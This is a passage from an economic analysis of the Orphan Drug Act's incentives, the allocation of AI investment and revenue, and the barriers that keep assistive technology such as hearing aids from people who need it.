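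The FDA approved 274 orphan drugs from 2006 to 2015, compared with 10 in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act. But biology and medicine also advanced a great deal over that time, so the increase alone doesn't show what the Act achieved.

Yin compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 uncommon diseases that exceeded the Orphan Drug Act's limit of 200,000 US patients. He took the diseases from a list that a patients' organisation drew up soon after the Act, so companies couldn't have invented any of them to qualify. He used trade publications to count the new clinical trials for each disease from 1981 to 1994. The Act raised the number of new trials for rare diseases by 68 percent relative to the others.

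New trials nearly tripled in the first three years, but after that the effect was less than half as large. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, trials doubled at first and then fell substantially. For diseases with between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, the initial rise was larger, and most of it lasted. Yin concludes that, for the rarest diseases, companies mainly tested drugs they had already found and put aside. In the published version, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), Yin suggests that tax credits do less for the smallest markets because they don't raise revenue.

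In his model, the number of patients needed to attract a first drug is proportional to the cost of developing one. Trials make up about two-thirds of that cost, so a 50 percent credit lowers the total by a third. If a disease needed 30,000 patients before the credit, it would need 20,000 afterwards, so a disease with 1,000 would still have too few. The trial counts are consistent with this. In the three years before the Act took effect, 61 of the rare diseases had at least one new trial. In the following eleven years, 226 did and nearly 800 had none.

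Yin had only three years of data from before the Act, and trials for rare diseases were already increasing in those years. The trade publication he relied on also grew until 1991, although he found no sign that the growth favoured rare diseases. The difference between the rarest diseases and the others is not statistically significant in his 2006 draft, so it is weaker evidence than the overall increase.

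Yin also found that companies got common diseases treated as rare by subdividing them. If 260,000 people have a disease, a company can seek approval for only the half who have reached a particular stage, a group below the limit of 200,000 patients. Subdividing can be medically justified, because a drug may work only for some patients. But companies ran many more trials for subdivisions of diseases slightly above the limit, and seldom subdivided diseases that already qualified. Doctors then prescribed the drugs far more often than the approved groups could explain, so companies were apparently selling them to the whole market.

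By his estimate, this artificial splitting accounts for about 25 percent of the trials the Act generated. At least 10 percent were trials companies would have run anyway under another label. The FDA couldn't easily prevent this because it had to decide on the designation before it could see who would use the drug.

Because more trials don't necessarily mean healthier patients, Lichtenberg and Waldfogel (2009), in *Does Misery Love Company*, looked at prescriptions and deaths for 479 groups of conditions, before the Act and again in the late 1990s. Before the Act, patients with a relatively uncommon condition, at the 25th percentile of frequency, got a prescription on 45 percent of doctor visits, compared with 62 percent for a condition at the 75th percentile. By the late 1990s the figures were 45 and 59 percent. On this comparison, the gap narrowed only because the figure for the common condition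 fell. The advantage of common conditions in the number of drugs per visit grew slightly.

Their evidence on deaths is more encouraging. Among people who died of a relatively uncommon condition, the share who died before age 55 fell from 21 to 16 percent, compared with a fall from 13 to 11 percent for a common one. The share also fell further for conditions where doctors prescribed more orphan drugs, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points for a condition with average orphan drug use, compared with an overall fall of 6.7 points.

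Lichtenberg and Waldfogel had data from only two points in time, nearly 20 years apart, and other treatments also changed over that period. The link between orphan drugs and early deaths is not statistically significant in one of the four versions of their analysis. Their disease categories are broad, and many very rare diseases have no category of their own. The results fit the view that the Act helped patients, but we can't use them to measure how much.

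### Whether companies still need the subsidy

Bagley and colleagues argue that the market has changed so much since 1983 that many orphan drugs would now be profitable without the Orphan Drug Act. In 2015 the median orphan drug in the United States cost nearly $100,000 a year, almost 20 times the median for other drugs. Vertex reported $700 million in 2016 revenue from Kalydeco, which treats people with a mutation found in 4 to 5 percent of cystic fibrosis patients, or at most 1,500 Americans.

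Manufacturers can charge such prices because insurers, rather than patients, usually pay them. An insurer can hardly refuse when a drug is the only treatment for a serious disease, and patients' organisations make refusal politically difficult. Insurers also resist a high price less when the drug treats a rare disease than when it treats a common one, because it adds little to their total spending. In claims from one large insurer, orphan drugs rose from 7.3 percent of spending on brand-name drugs in 1995–2005 to 20.6 percent in 2006–2016. These figures leave out manufacturers' rebates and most drugs given in hospital, so they are better evidence of the trend than of the exact share.

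Small markets can also protect a company from competition. A generic manufacturer has to pay to enter the market, and the original company can cut its price in response. With few patients to share, the generic manufacturer may decide not to enter even after the patent and the exclusivity have expired. The original company can then keep charging a high price for years, which makes the drug more profitable than its number of patients suggests. Bagley and colleagues conclude that where this happens, exclusivity adds little and the tax credit is a windfall.

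Companies can also collect the Orphan Drug Act's benefits for drugs that already sell well. Enbrel was first approved for rheumatoid arthritis, which affects about 1.5 million Americans, and later gained orphan status for a rare form of arthritis in children. In such cases the Act pays for trials of an existing drug rather than the development of a new one. Those trials can still be useful, since they show whether the drug works in the rarer disease, and insurers may refuse to cover the drug for that use without them.

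The usual reply is that most rare diseases still have no approved treatment. GAO's *Rare Disease Drugs* (2024), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, says that there are up to 10,000 rare diseases and that only 5 percent have an FDA-approved treatment. That figure measures diseases rather than patients, so a disease with 20 known cases counts the same as one with 150,000. Many of the untreated diseases may also lack a drug because nobody understands them well enough to design one, and for those, basic research would help more than a larger reward.

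The reply is also compatible with the criticism. Companies can collect a subsidy they don't need on drugs like the third one in the table while drugs for thousands of diseases remain in the position of the first. Bagley and colleagues accept that there would be fewer orphan drugs without the Act, and that earlier studies can't show how many of today's drugs depend on it. The evidence most strongly supports the limited conclusion that a credit based on the number of patients gives too much to drugs with high prices and too little to those with the smallest markets. The 1983 profit test targeted the right drugs, but it was so hard to pass that companies wouldn't use it.

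### Approvals, prices and vouchers up to 2026

Orphan drugs made up more than half of the new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved from 2020 to 2024, including 26 of 50 in 2024, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Orphan Drugs*, a trade association article. In 2025 they made up 23 of 46, including treatments for two rare mitochondrial diseases, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. The cut in the tax credit has not stopped companies from developing orphan drugs. But a drug often takes more than ten years to develop, so many of these projects began when the credit was still 50 percent, and any fall in new projects might not show in approvals until the 2030s.

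The highest prices have continued to rise. In 2024 the American list price of Lenmeldy, a one-time gene therapy for a fatal inherited disease of the nervous system, was $4.25 million. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs, but exempted orphan drugs that treat only one rare disease. That gave companies a reason not to test a drug for a second rare disease. A 2025 law extended the exemption, starting in 2028, to drugs that treat several rare diseases and no common ones.

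Congress has also created a reward that doesn't depend on the size of the market. A company that wins approval for an eligible drug can receive a priority review voucher, which entitles it to a faster FDA review of any other drug. The FDA aims to finish a priority review in about six months, compared with ten for a standard one. Four extra months on the market are worth a lot for a drug with billions of dollars in expected sales. A company without such a drug can sell its voucher to one that has one. Companies have paid between about $67 million and $350 million for a voucher.

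Congress introduced vouchers for tropical diseases in 2007 and for rare childhood diseases in 2012. The children's programme lapsed in December 2024. In February 2026, Congress renewed it until September 2029.

A voucher can make a drug profitable when a tax credit can't. In the invented example, the drug with $30 million of revenue loses $95 million with today's credit. If the company also receives a voucher and sells it for $100 million, it makes a profit of $5 million. The voucher is a form of pull funding. The company receives it only if the drug is approved, so the company bears the cost of failure.

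Vouchers have drawbacks. A drug that helps a little earns the same voucher as one that cures, and so does a drug that would have been profitable without one. Voucher prices fall as more reach the market, so a company deciding whether to develop a drug can't easily predict the reward. Faster reviews also take up FDA staff time. There is little good evidence on how many drugs exist because of vouchers, so the case for them rests mostly on the arithmetic.

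### What carries over to AI products

AI developers, like drug developers, probably put more effort where they expect more revenue. Finkelstein's and Yin's results suggest that the quickest response to a new reward comes from products that are nearly ready. AI companies may have many of these, since a general model can often do things that nobody has yet turned into a product for a particular group. A reward could therefore bring results faster than in medicine, where even a shelved drug needs years of trials.

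A tax credit for developing accessible software should have the same limits as the one for drugs. It would help products that nearly break even, but would do little for a group of a few hundred people. Companies would also have a reason to relabel what they already make, for example by presenting an ordinary reading assistant as an aid for people with dyslexia. Society loses nothing if other people use the assistant too, but the public has paid for something the company would have built anyway.

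The high prices that made rare diseases profitable are much less likely to carry over to AI. They depend on insurers who pay for the drugs and find it hard to refuse, and few AI products have a payer like that. Someone who buys an app to describe their surroundings usually pays for it personally, so having few users normally means little revenue. The success of orphan drugs is therefore poor evidence that the market will serve small groups of AI users without help.

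Software also has weaker protection from copying than drugs do. Copyright covers a program's code, but a rival can often write different code that does the same job, and no regulator will keep the rival's version off the market for seven years. A very small market may still deter rivals, as it deters makers of generic drugs. But having no competitors doesn't make a product profitable if the first company can't charge much for it.

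The largest difference between drugs and AI products may be that a drug must pass a regulator's test of whether it works. The test is expensive, and in Yin's model it raises the number of patients a disease must have before any company will develop a drug for it. Most AI products face no such test, so their fixed costs can be far lower and they can serve much smaller groups. AI may also reduce the cost of finding treatments for rare diseases, but those treatments still have to go through trials.

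The test also lets insurers know that an approved drug has worked in trials, and lets the government know when a company has earned its exclusivity or voucher. Most AI aids have no equivalent test. A government that wanted to copy the Orphan Drug Act for AI would have to decide which groups count as small and how to check that a product helps them. The cost of that check would raise the number of users a product needs to break even.

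## What AI developers, investors and donors now pay for

If AI developers respond to expected revenue as drug companies do, they should spend most of their money on products with many buyers or well-funded buyers. The figures for 2025 and 2026 broadly fit that prediction. But the people who compile them do so for investors and managers, and their categories don't show how much goes to products for disabled or older people.

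### Where investors put their money

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The figure comes from the data company Quid, which counts private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It excludes takeovers, public share offerings, government funds and large companies' spending from their own budgets. The last exclusion matters because Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025, though not all of it was for AI.

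| Field | Private investment, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2bn | 41.6% |
| Data management and processing | $31.6bn | 9.2% |
| Medicine, drugs and biotechnology | $27.2bn | 7.9% |
| Retail, law, accounting, marketing and personnel | $15.2bn | 4.4% |
| Self-driving vehicles | $7.9bn | 2.3% |
| Education | $1.4bn | 0.4% |

The table combines some of Quid's 25 fields and leaves out others. None of the 25 covers accessibility, assistive technology or ageing, so a company making a reading aid for blind people would appear under healthcare, robotics or another field.

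Health received nearly twice as much investment as retail, law, accounting, marketing and personnel combined, so investors are not simply avoiding serious needs. Health also has insurers and governments that pay. But the comparison somewhat overstates health's lead, because companies that develop general models, such as OpenAI, raise money for the model as a whole and then earn much of their revenue from office work.

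### What brings in revenue

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that business customers supplied more than half of that quarter's revenue, partly because of tools that write software with little supervision.

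Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, depends on businesses even more. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put their share of revenue at roughly 80 percent. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company took in that amount in the first half of 2026, and that its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Rijo (2026), citing the company's share prospectus in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that business customers' non-coding staff spend an average of less than $75 a month each, while 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. Programming and automated systems therefore probably account for much of the revenue, but none of these figures separates coding from other work.

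News reports often give "run-rate revenue", a projection of annual revenue from recent sales. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, according to a Reuters columnist quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026). For a fast-growing company, the result is well above its revenue over the past year.

### What people use the models for

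AI's uses are more varied than its sources of revenue, because many users pay little or nothing. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) covers conversations in Claude's chat service and in Cowork, its tool for office tasks. About 35 percent of these conversations were personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends, when people more often sought emotional support and asked medical questions. An automated classifier also labelled each conversation by its main output. Explanations made up 17 percent, documents and reports 15 percent, guidance 11 percent, and code and other technical work about a sixth.

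These shares count each conversation once, whether it is a request for a recipe or an afternoon of work, and they leave out Claude Code, the company's separate programming tool. They are therefore weak evidence of where the money comes from. Work conversations about tasks typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about tasks typical of the worst-paid third. For customers who pay by the token, highly paid work therefore makes up a larger share of spending than of conversations.

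Coding's share is larger when use is sorted by task instead of output. It was 35 percent of use on Claude's website in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The ten most common tasks' share of traffic fell from 24 to 19 percent in three months. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) explains this fall as a normal pattern of adoption, in which early users favour a few valuable uses such as coding and later users bring a much wider range of tasks.

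In a McKinsey survey cited by Stanford HAI, 88 percent of organisations reported using AI in at least one part of their business. The most common uses were managing knowledge in professional firms and writing software in technology companies, both at 58 percent.

These categories don't show how much of the use is by disabled people. When a blind person asks what is in a photograph, the classifier would probably categorize the exchange as an explanation.

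### Money given for social aims

Company programmes for accessibility and global health are small beside commercial investment. In 2018 Microsoft promised $25 million over five years for its AI for Accessibility programme. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African health clinics by 2028. Private investors put $2.5 billion into AI for marketing and digital advertising in 2025 alone. The programme figures leave out some company spending on the same aims, because the pay of engineers who make an ordinary product work with a screen reader usually comes from that product's budget.

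Foundations have promised larger sums. Ten American foundations formed Humanity AI in October 2025 and pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI in fields such as education, democracy and employment. The same month, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and protection against AI's risks. It set no deadline for spending the money.

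Anthropic also has a legal duty to consider more than profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company could serve that purpose in many ways without building any product for a small group.

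The largest philanthropic sums are still only forecasts. In August 2026 CGD wrote that the AI boom could bring $37 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years. That would equal 11 to 29 percent of private AI investment in 2025. CGD does not show how it calculated the range, and any such forecast depends on AI companies' share prices and how much their owners choose to give.

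The estimate is also of money made from AI, which donors may spend on anything. CGD proposes seven projects for these donors, covering medicines, vaccines, a diagnostic test, water sensors and livestock emissions. None is an aid for disabled or older people. A donor who wants the most health per dollar has good reason to start with infections in newborn babies, so even generous giving could leave assistive technology no better funded.

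### Whether companies change what researchers study

Companies also influence which ideas others can develop. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. These figures measure industry's control of people and computing power, but a company with both could still study the same subjects as a university.

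*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) analysed the text of AI papers to compare their topics. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than university research. It concentrated on deep learning, the family of methods that needs the most data and computing, and focused less on health applications and AI's effects on society.

In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), Ahmed, Das and colleagues examined more than 6 million articles and found that most AI companies did little or no research on the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI. The companies' published research on these aspects covered fewer topics than academic research.

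Both comparisons are correlations. Companies may hire people who already prefer deep learning, so following the same researchers as they move from universities to companies would be a better test. The narrowing may also have been a good choice, because today's general models came out of deep learning and health researchers now use them. Neither study counts work on assistive technology, so they support a general worry about subjects with little commercial value more than a specific one about disabled people.

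### Why uneven spending may still be sensible

A small share of AI funding can be enough to serve a small group. If 100 aids for disabled people each cost $30 million to develop, the total would be $3 billion, less than 1 percent of private AI investment in 2025. Spending totals don't show what another million dollars would achieve in each field. But if these aids are missing, funding them would take very little from everything else.

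Coding and office tools may also be worth what customers pay for them. A company that keeps paying for a coding tool presumably gets at least that much value from it, and when its competitors use similar tools, its customers eventually benefit from lower prices or better products. Stanford HAI cites studies in which AI raised productivity by 14 to 15 percent in customer support and 26 percent in software development.

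It also cites a 50 percent gain in marketing output, which is harder to count as a benefit to society. If every shop produces 50 percent more advertisements, much of what each one gains comes from its rivals, as with the two email tools in the earlier example. So revenue is probably a better guide to social value for software development than for advertising, though no one seems to have measured the difference for AI.

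Much of the $143.2 billion, the largest item in the investment table, pays for models and computing that have more than one use. A company may train a model to sell coding tools and find that it also reads handwriting or describes pictures, including for disabled users. Counting the whole cost as spending on coding would make the allocation look more lopsided than it is. Such reuse may still not give small groups what they need, because someone has to adapt and test the product.

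### What free chatbots are worth to users

Revenue also doesn't measure the benefit to people who pay nothing. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated this benefit by asking American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for one month in exchange for money. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it up to $500 is the average value per user.

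That average was $124.50 a month in March 2026. Multiplying it by 115.3 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus, the benefit to users beyond what they pay, of $172 billion a year. The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since estimated $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users grew after March, but the value per user fell slightly.

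Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the 2025 surplus with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue. Even if Americans paid all of that revenue, the companies collected only about 11 percent of the surplus and revenue combined. This percentage is rough, because the revenue figure rests on a forecast and OpenAI alone took in $13 billion that year from consumers and businesses together. Still, it suggests that chatbot companies capture only a small share of the value their products create, and judging the allocation by revenue alone would badly understate what consumers get from it.

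Another weakness is that nearly half of the average surplus estimate comes from the 12 percent of users who refused to give up the tools even for $500. The method values each of these refusals at $500. Half of users would have given up the tools for $11.48 or less, and they account for under 5 percent of the total. Some of those who refused may depend on a chatbot that much, in which case the $500 cap understates their benefit. Others may have disliked the question or doubted the hypothetical offer.

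Older users valued the tools somewhat more, and income made little difference. But the total covers only people aged 18 to 64, and the analysis does not include disability. The survey therefore can't show whether those who refused $500 include small groups such as people who depend on a chatbot to read their mail.

### The missing measurements

To test for misdirection directly, researchers would need data on spending by intended use, including companies' internal spending, matched to the number of people who benefit and how much each gains. The gains would have to be measured on one scale, such as QALYs or money adjusted for income. Quid has data on investment by type of company, AI developers have records of use, and the Stanford team has values per user. None publishes all three together.

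Broader indices of AI don't fill the gap. *Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and finds that most describe trends or measure what models can do, and offer little insight into how to judge effects on society. Its own index rates whether a system is affordable and practical for people in poorer countries. Those are conditions for benefiting from the system, but the index doesn't measure the benefit itself.

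Part of the work would be fairly easy. Anthropic has already linked about 9,700 survey answers to records of how the same people use Claude, using methods designed to protect their privacy. That survey is mainly about work, but a similar one could ask about disability and what users would lose without the tool. It would need to recruit disabled people specifically, because a random sample of 2,000 users would include only about 20 people from a group that makes up 1 percent of users.

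Even a complete set of matched figures would show only the average benefit of spending, not the benefit of spending more. To estimate that, researchers could study AI the way Finkelstein studied vaccines, by tracking what happens when an insurer or government starts paying for one kind of aid and not another. They would need data on users' lives from before the payments began.

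## Why assistive devices do not reach most people who need them

Assistive technology means products that help people with impairments to function, from wheelchairs and hearing aids to software that describes images. It has a much longer record than AI. Many of these products work well and have been sold for decades, yet large numbers of people who would benefit from them don't have them.

### How many people go without

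More than 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product, and the number may reach 3.5 billion by 2050, according to *Systems strengthening for assistive technology* (2026) by ATscale, an international partnership that works to widen access in poorer countries. The 2.5 billion figure comes from a 2022 report by the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, and is more than double WHO's earlier estimate of about 1 billion (Health Policy Watch, *One In Three People Globally Need Assistive Technologies; ‘Stunning Disparity’ In Access*).

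WHO and UNICEF also estimated that nearly 1 billion people lacked an assistive product they needed. Across the countries they compared, the share of people who had the products they needed ranged from 3 percent in the poorest to 90 percent in the richest. ATscale (2026) still puts that share at 3 percent in some low-income countries, and reports that parts of the Pacific meet only 5 to 15 percent of needs.

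WHO gathered most of the data between 2019 and 2021, so they are now at least five years old. Some came from household surveys that asked people which products they used, which they needed and what stopped them from getting more. Such surveys can miss the needs of people who have never heard of a product that would help them. The total includes spectacles, so someone who needs reading glasses counts the same as someone who needs a powered wheelchair. With spectacles included, most people in need worldwide have at least one product, but most of those in the poorest countries have none, and even in the United States most people who need hearing aids go without them.

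Market-research firms sell forecasts of the assistive technology market's size, which start-ups often quote to investors. These forecasts are poor evidence of need or revenue because their totals depend heavily on whether they include spectacles, hospital beds or ordinary phones, and buyers can rarely check the method.

Multiplying the number of people who need an assistive device by its price is an especially misleading way to estimate its market. About 38 million American adults have some hearing loss (Itatani and Zavaglia, 2026, *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors*), and before 2022 a pair of prescription hearing aids cost $4,744 on average (Garden-Monheit, Ramamurti and Freer, *Within Earshot*). Multiplying the two gives a market of $180 billion. But if a fifth of those people buy aids and each pair lasts five years, annual sales are only about $7 billion.

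### Where the chain from need to use breaks

People with the same diagnosis often need different products. A wheelchair has to suit its user's body, home and local roads, and a specialist has to shape the socket of an artificial leg to fit one person's limb. *Towards the Adoption of Digital Assistive Technologies in the UK* (Baskerville, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers have produced thousands of assistive technologies, with little agreement on how to classify them. Students working with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote the report.

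Variety leads to small production runs, which raise prices. Suppose a company spends $2 million designing, testing and certifying a device. That adds $2 to the cost of each unit if it sells a million, and $400 if it sells 5,000. Companies can reduce the problem by mass-producing standard parts, but somebody still has to fit the parts to the user.

Skipping tests on assistive devices saves money but can leave users with poor products. ATscale attributes the poor quality of devices in low- and middle-income countries partly to too little testing and too few technical standards. It also cites high costs, limited supply and products that don't suit local conditions. For example, a wheelchair built for smooth floors may not last long on unpaved roads.

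Fitting and training can cost more than the device. *Exploring the Influence of Online Price Anchoring and Attribute Framing* cites an estimate that the devices account for only a third of what people pay for hearing aids at a clinic. The rest covers professional services and overheads. So if a manufacturer halved the price of its devices, the bill for a $4,700 pair would fall by less than $800.

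Less specialised staff can do some of this work. Itatani and Zavaglia describe a Chinese trial in which community health workers supplied hearing aids to people with hearing loss. The trial had 221 participants, and those who got aids scored 1.57 points better on a 15-point depression scale than those still on a waiting list. Everyone knew which group they were in, so the attention that came with the aids may account for some of the improvement.

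Apps that describe images for blind people avoid most manufacturing costs, but their users still need a phone and often help getting started. More than 80 percent of disabled people live in low- and middle-income countries, where many can't afford a suitable phone, let alone a prosthesis.

In richer countries, the buyer is often a public body with budget problems. British councils buy much of the assistive technology that people use at home. Baskerville and colleagues report that some councils' core budgets fell by almost half in a decade, and that eight councils issued formal notices of financial distress in six years, after none in the previous 18. A council also pays the full price of a device while much of the benefit goes to the user, relatives or the health service, so it can have good financial reasons to buy fewer devices than would be best for society.

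ATscale claims that each dollar invested in assistive technology returns nine dollars. ATscale campaigns for more spending, and its figure averages very different products, so it is a poor guide to the return on any particular device. But even if the true return is half as large, a lack of benefit doesn't explain why people go without these products.

### Hearing loss as a test of market size

Small markets do not seem to be the main obstacle, since hearing aids have a large market and still do not reach most people who need them. Age-related hearing loss affects about two-thirds of Americans over 70. Only 30 to 40 percent of older Americans with hearing loss typically get hearing aids, according to *Facilitators and Barriers to Over-the-Counter Hearing Aid Use in People With Dementia*. Itatani and Zavaglia estimate that under 20 percent of all adults who could benefit from hearing aids use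 them. The figures differ partly because they cover different age groups, and younger people with mild loss are probably less likely to buy an aid.

Hearing aids have become far smaller and more comfortable since the 1950s, but Popular Science's *Why aren’t more people buying over-the-counter hearing aids?* reports that the share of people using them has risen only modestly.

Price is one likely reason. Itatani and Zavaglia cite an analysis which found that a typical price of $2,500 for hearing aids, including professional services, was out of reach for about 77 percent of Americans with hearing loss. Most have had to pay it themselves. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it barred the programme from paying for hearing aids or for examinations to fit them, and that exclusion still applies. According to the trade site Hearing Tracker, policymakers at the time regarded hearing loss as a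 normal part of ageing, and private insurers followed Medicare's lead. The *HEAR Act* (2025), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require Medicare to cover hearing aids.

However, about half of Americans on Medicare already have some hearing coverage. UCSF EARS's *Medicare & Medicaid Coverage for Hearing Care* (2025) reports that 54 percent of people on Medicare belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits, and that 97 percent of those plans include some help with hearing. The amount of help varies widely, so low use among people with this coverage doesn't show that full coverage would fail.

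### What happened when prices fell

A change in American law is a better test of the effect of price. Congress voted in 2017 to allow the sale of hearing aids over the counter, and the FDA's rule took effect in October 2022. Adults who think they have mild to moderate hearing loss can now buy aids in shops or online without an examination or prescription.

Cheap hearing aids would be of little use if buyers couldn't fit them. Self-fitting seems to work for many people with milder loss, but some will need help. In the largest trial that Itatani and Zavaglia review, 584 adults aged 50 to 79 received the same hearing aids and either had an audiologist fit them or fitted them themselves. After six months, the self-fitting group was doing about as well as the other. In another trial, with 245 people, the audiologists' patients reported more benefit, although the simulated over-the-counter group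 also improved. Usability studies found that many older adults struggled to complete the fitting without mistakes.

Hearing-aid prices fell substantially. *Are Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids Affordable, Accessible, and Satisfactory?* (2025) analyses MarkeTrak survey responses from nearly 5,000 American adults who said they had trouble hearing. The hearing-aid industry's trade association runs the survey every few years.

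| Owners' answers | Prescription aids | OTC aids |
|---|---|---|
| Median price of one aid | $1,560 | $150 |
| A professional assessed their hearing | 97% | 72% |
| A professional helped them choose | 92% | 59% |
| A professional did the first fitting | 93% | 56% |
| Satisfied with the aids | 83% | 76% |

The paper cites research suggesting that more than 90 percent of Americans with hearing loss could afford to spend $250 in total. A pair of over-the-counter (OTC) hearing aids at the median price costs $300, so most people could probably afford one. But only about 6 percent of those with hearing trouble had bought an OTC aid. A third of these buyers also owned a prescription aid, so OTC aids raised the share of people with any hearing device by only 4 percentage points.

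Hearing aid ownership was already growing before the rule. It was about 25 percent in a MarkeTrak survey published in 2009, 30 percent in 2015 and 39 percent in the latest survey. Some people who bought OTC aids might therefore have bought a prescription pair a few years later without the rule.

The survey is also early and imperfect. Respondents completed it online in October and November 2024 (Hearing Review, 2025), only two years after the rule took effect. The comparison of owners includes only 235 people with OTC aids. Thirty percent of them said they got the aids from a clinic, hospital or specialist hearing shop, so some may have been unsure which kind they owned.

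Still, a product that costs 90 percent less has attracted few new users, which is strong evidence that price is only part of the problem. Garden-Monheit and colleagues also conclude that uptake has been much slower than expected, and they say that people hesitate to buy a medical device without professional help. Retailers worry that customers won't buy OTC aids, and few insurers cover them. The survey fits this explanation, since most buyers of OTC aids had sought the professional help that the law no longer requires, and the rule did not make that help cheaper. Stigma matters too, and many people don't think their hearing is bad enough to need an aid.

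Garden-Monheit and colleagues also blame a lack of competition. Five manufacturers, Sonova, WS Audiology, Demant, GN and Starkey, still control most of the market. According to *Consolidation and Structural Barriers Undermine Potential of OTC Hearing Aids*, they also own chains of clinics and the companies that manage hearing benefits for insurers, so they can steer patients toward expensive prescription aids. The paper comes from the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated markets. It explains why the companies would steer patients and how they could do it, but doesn't show how many people would have chosen a cheaper aid.

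### Earbuds that work as hearing aids

Earbuds have spread faster than over-the-counter (OTC) hearing aids. In the MarkeTrak survey, about 21 percent of people with hearing trouble owned earbuds with a feature meant to improve hearing. These earbuds added 8 percentage points to the share of people with any device, twice as much as OTC aids did.

In September 2024 the FDA authorised Apple software that turns some AirPods Pro earbuds into an over-the-counter hearing aid. In a study of 118 people, those who set up the software themselves reported about as much benefit as those who had a professional fit their earbuds. The earbuds cost $249, according to AARP's *FDA Approves Software to Turn Some AirPods Into Hearing Aids* (2024). The MarkeTrak survey began only weeks after the authorisation, so the 21 percent must mostly reflect simpler features, such as one that makes a nearby voice louder.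 The survey therefore provides little evidence of what Apple's hearing-aid software has achieved.

Apple has a cost advantage over specialist companies. It had already designed the earbuds for listening to music, so the hearing feature added only the cost of its software and trials. People who would be embarrassed to wear a hearing aid may also be happy to wear earbuds.

A device designed for everyone may not suit people with greater needs. *Electroacoustic Verification Comparison of AirPods Pro 2nd and 3rd Generations* found in laboratory tests that the earbuds amplified sound less than professionally fitted hearing aids, particularly at low frequencies for people with moderate hearing loss. In a South African study of 25 people, users found Apple's feature easy to operate, but it didn't clearly help them understand speech in background noise.

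Other electronics companies are following Apple. In September 2026 Anker, best known for phone chargers, announced a self-fitting hearing aid that uses AI to make speech clearer in noisy places (Strom, *Anker Enters OTC Hearing Aid Market With AI-Powered RIC Device*, 2026). More products may not be enough. Kathryn Phillips and Christine Cassel found that four years of over-the-counter sales had brought more choice and lower prices, but people still faced significant barriers to adopting and using the aids (summarised in UCSF's *Why It's Still Hard to Get the Right Over-the-Counter Hearing Aid*, 2026).

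### Why insurers pay for rare diseases and not for common impairments

Hearing loss is about 25,000 times as common among Americans as the mutation that the cystic fibrosis drug Kalydeco treats. Yet to match Kalydeco's 2016 revenue of $700 million, a company would have to sell about 148,000 pairs of prescription hearing aids at the average price, or 2.3 million pairs of over-the-counter aids at the median price.

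Insurers' budgets help to explain the difference, because a device that many people need can cost an insurer more in total than a far more expensive treatment that few people need. Suppose an insurer has 29 million members, roughly as many as traditional Medicare. Treating 1,500 of them at $100,000 each a year costs about $5 per member. Buying a $4,744 pair of hearing aids for one member in ten costs about $474 per member.

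Medicare makes a similar distinction within hearing loss. It pays for cochlear implants, which cost tens of thousands of dollars and help a much smaller group with severe loss, because it classes them as prosthetic devices rather than hearing aids. The greater need per person is a good reason to put implants first, but it doesn't justify paying nothing toward ordinary hearing aids.

However, companies have entered the hearing aid market despite the lack of insurance coverage. Five large manufacturers built a business on people who could pay for themselves, and electronics companies are now joining them. Good hearing aids are already on sale, so the main problem is getting them to the people who need them. A payer's refusal to cover a device is more likely to stop its development when most users cannot afford to buy it themselves.

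In 2003 Johnson & Johnson began selling the iBOT, a powered wheelchair that could climb stairs and raise its user to eye level with people standing nearby. In 2006 Medicare decided to cover only the functions of an ordinary powered wheelchair, because it judged the others not primarily medical. Few users could afford to pay the difference, although climbing stairs may have been the function they valued most. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the iBOT in 2009.

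### Whether companies overlook a large market

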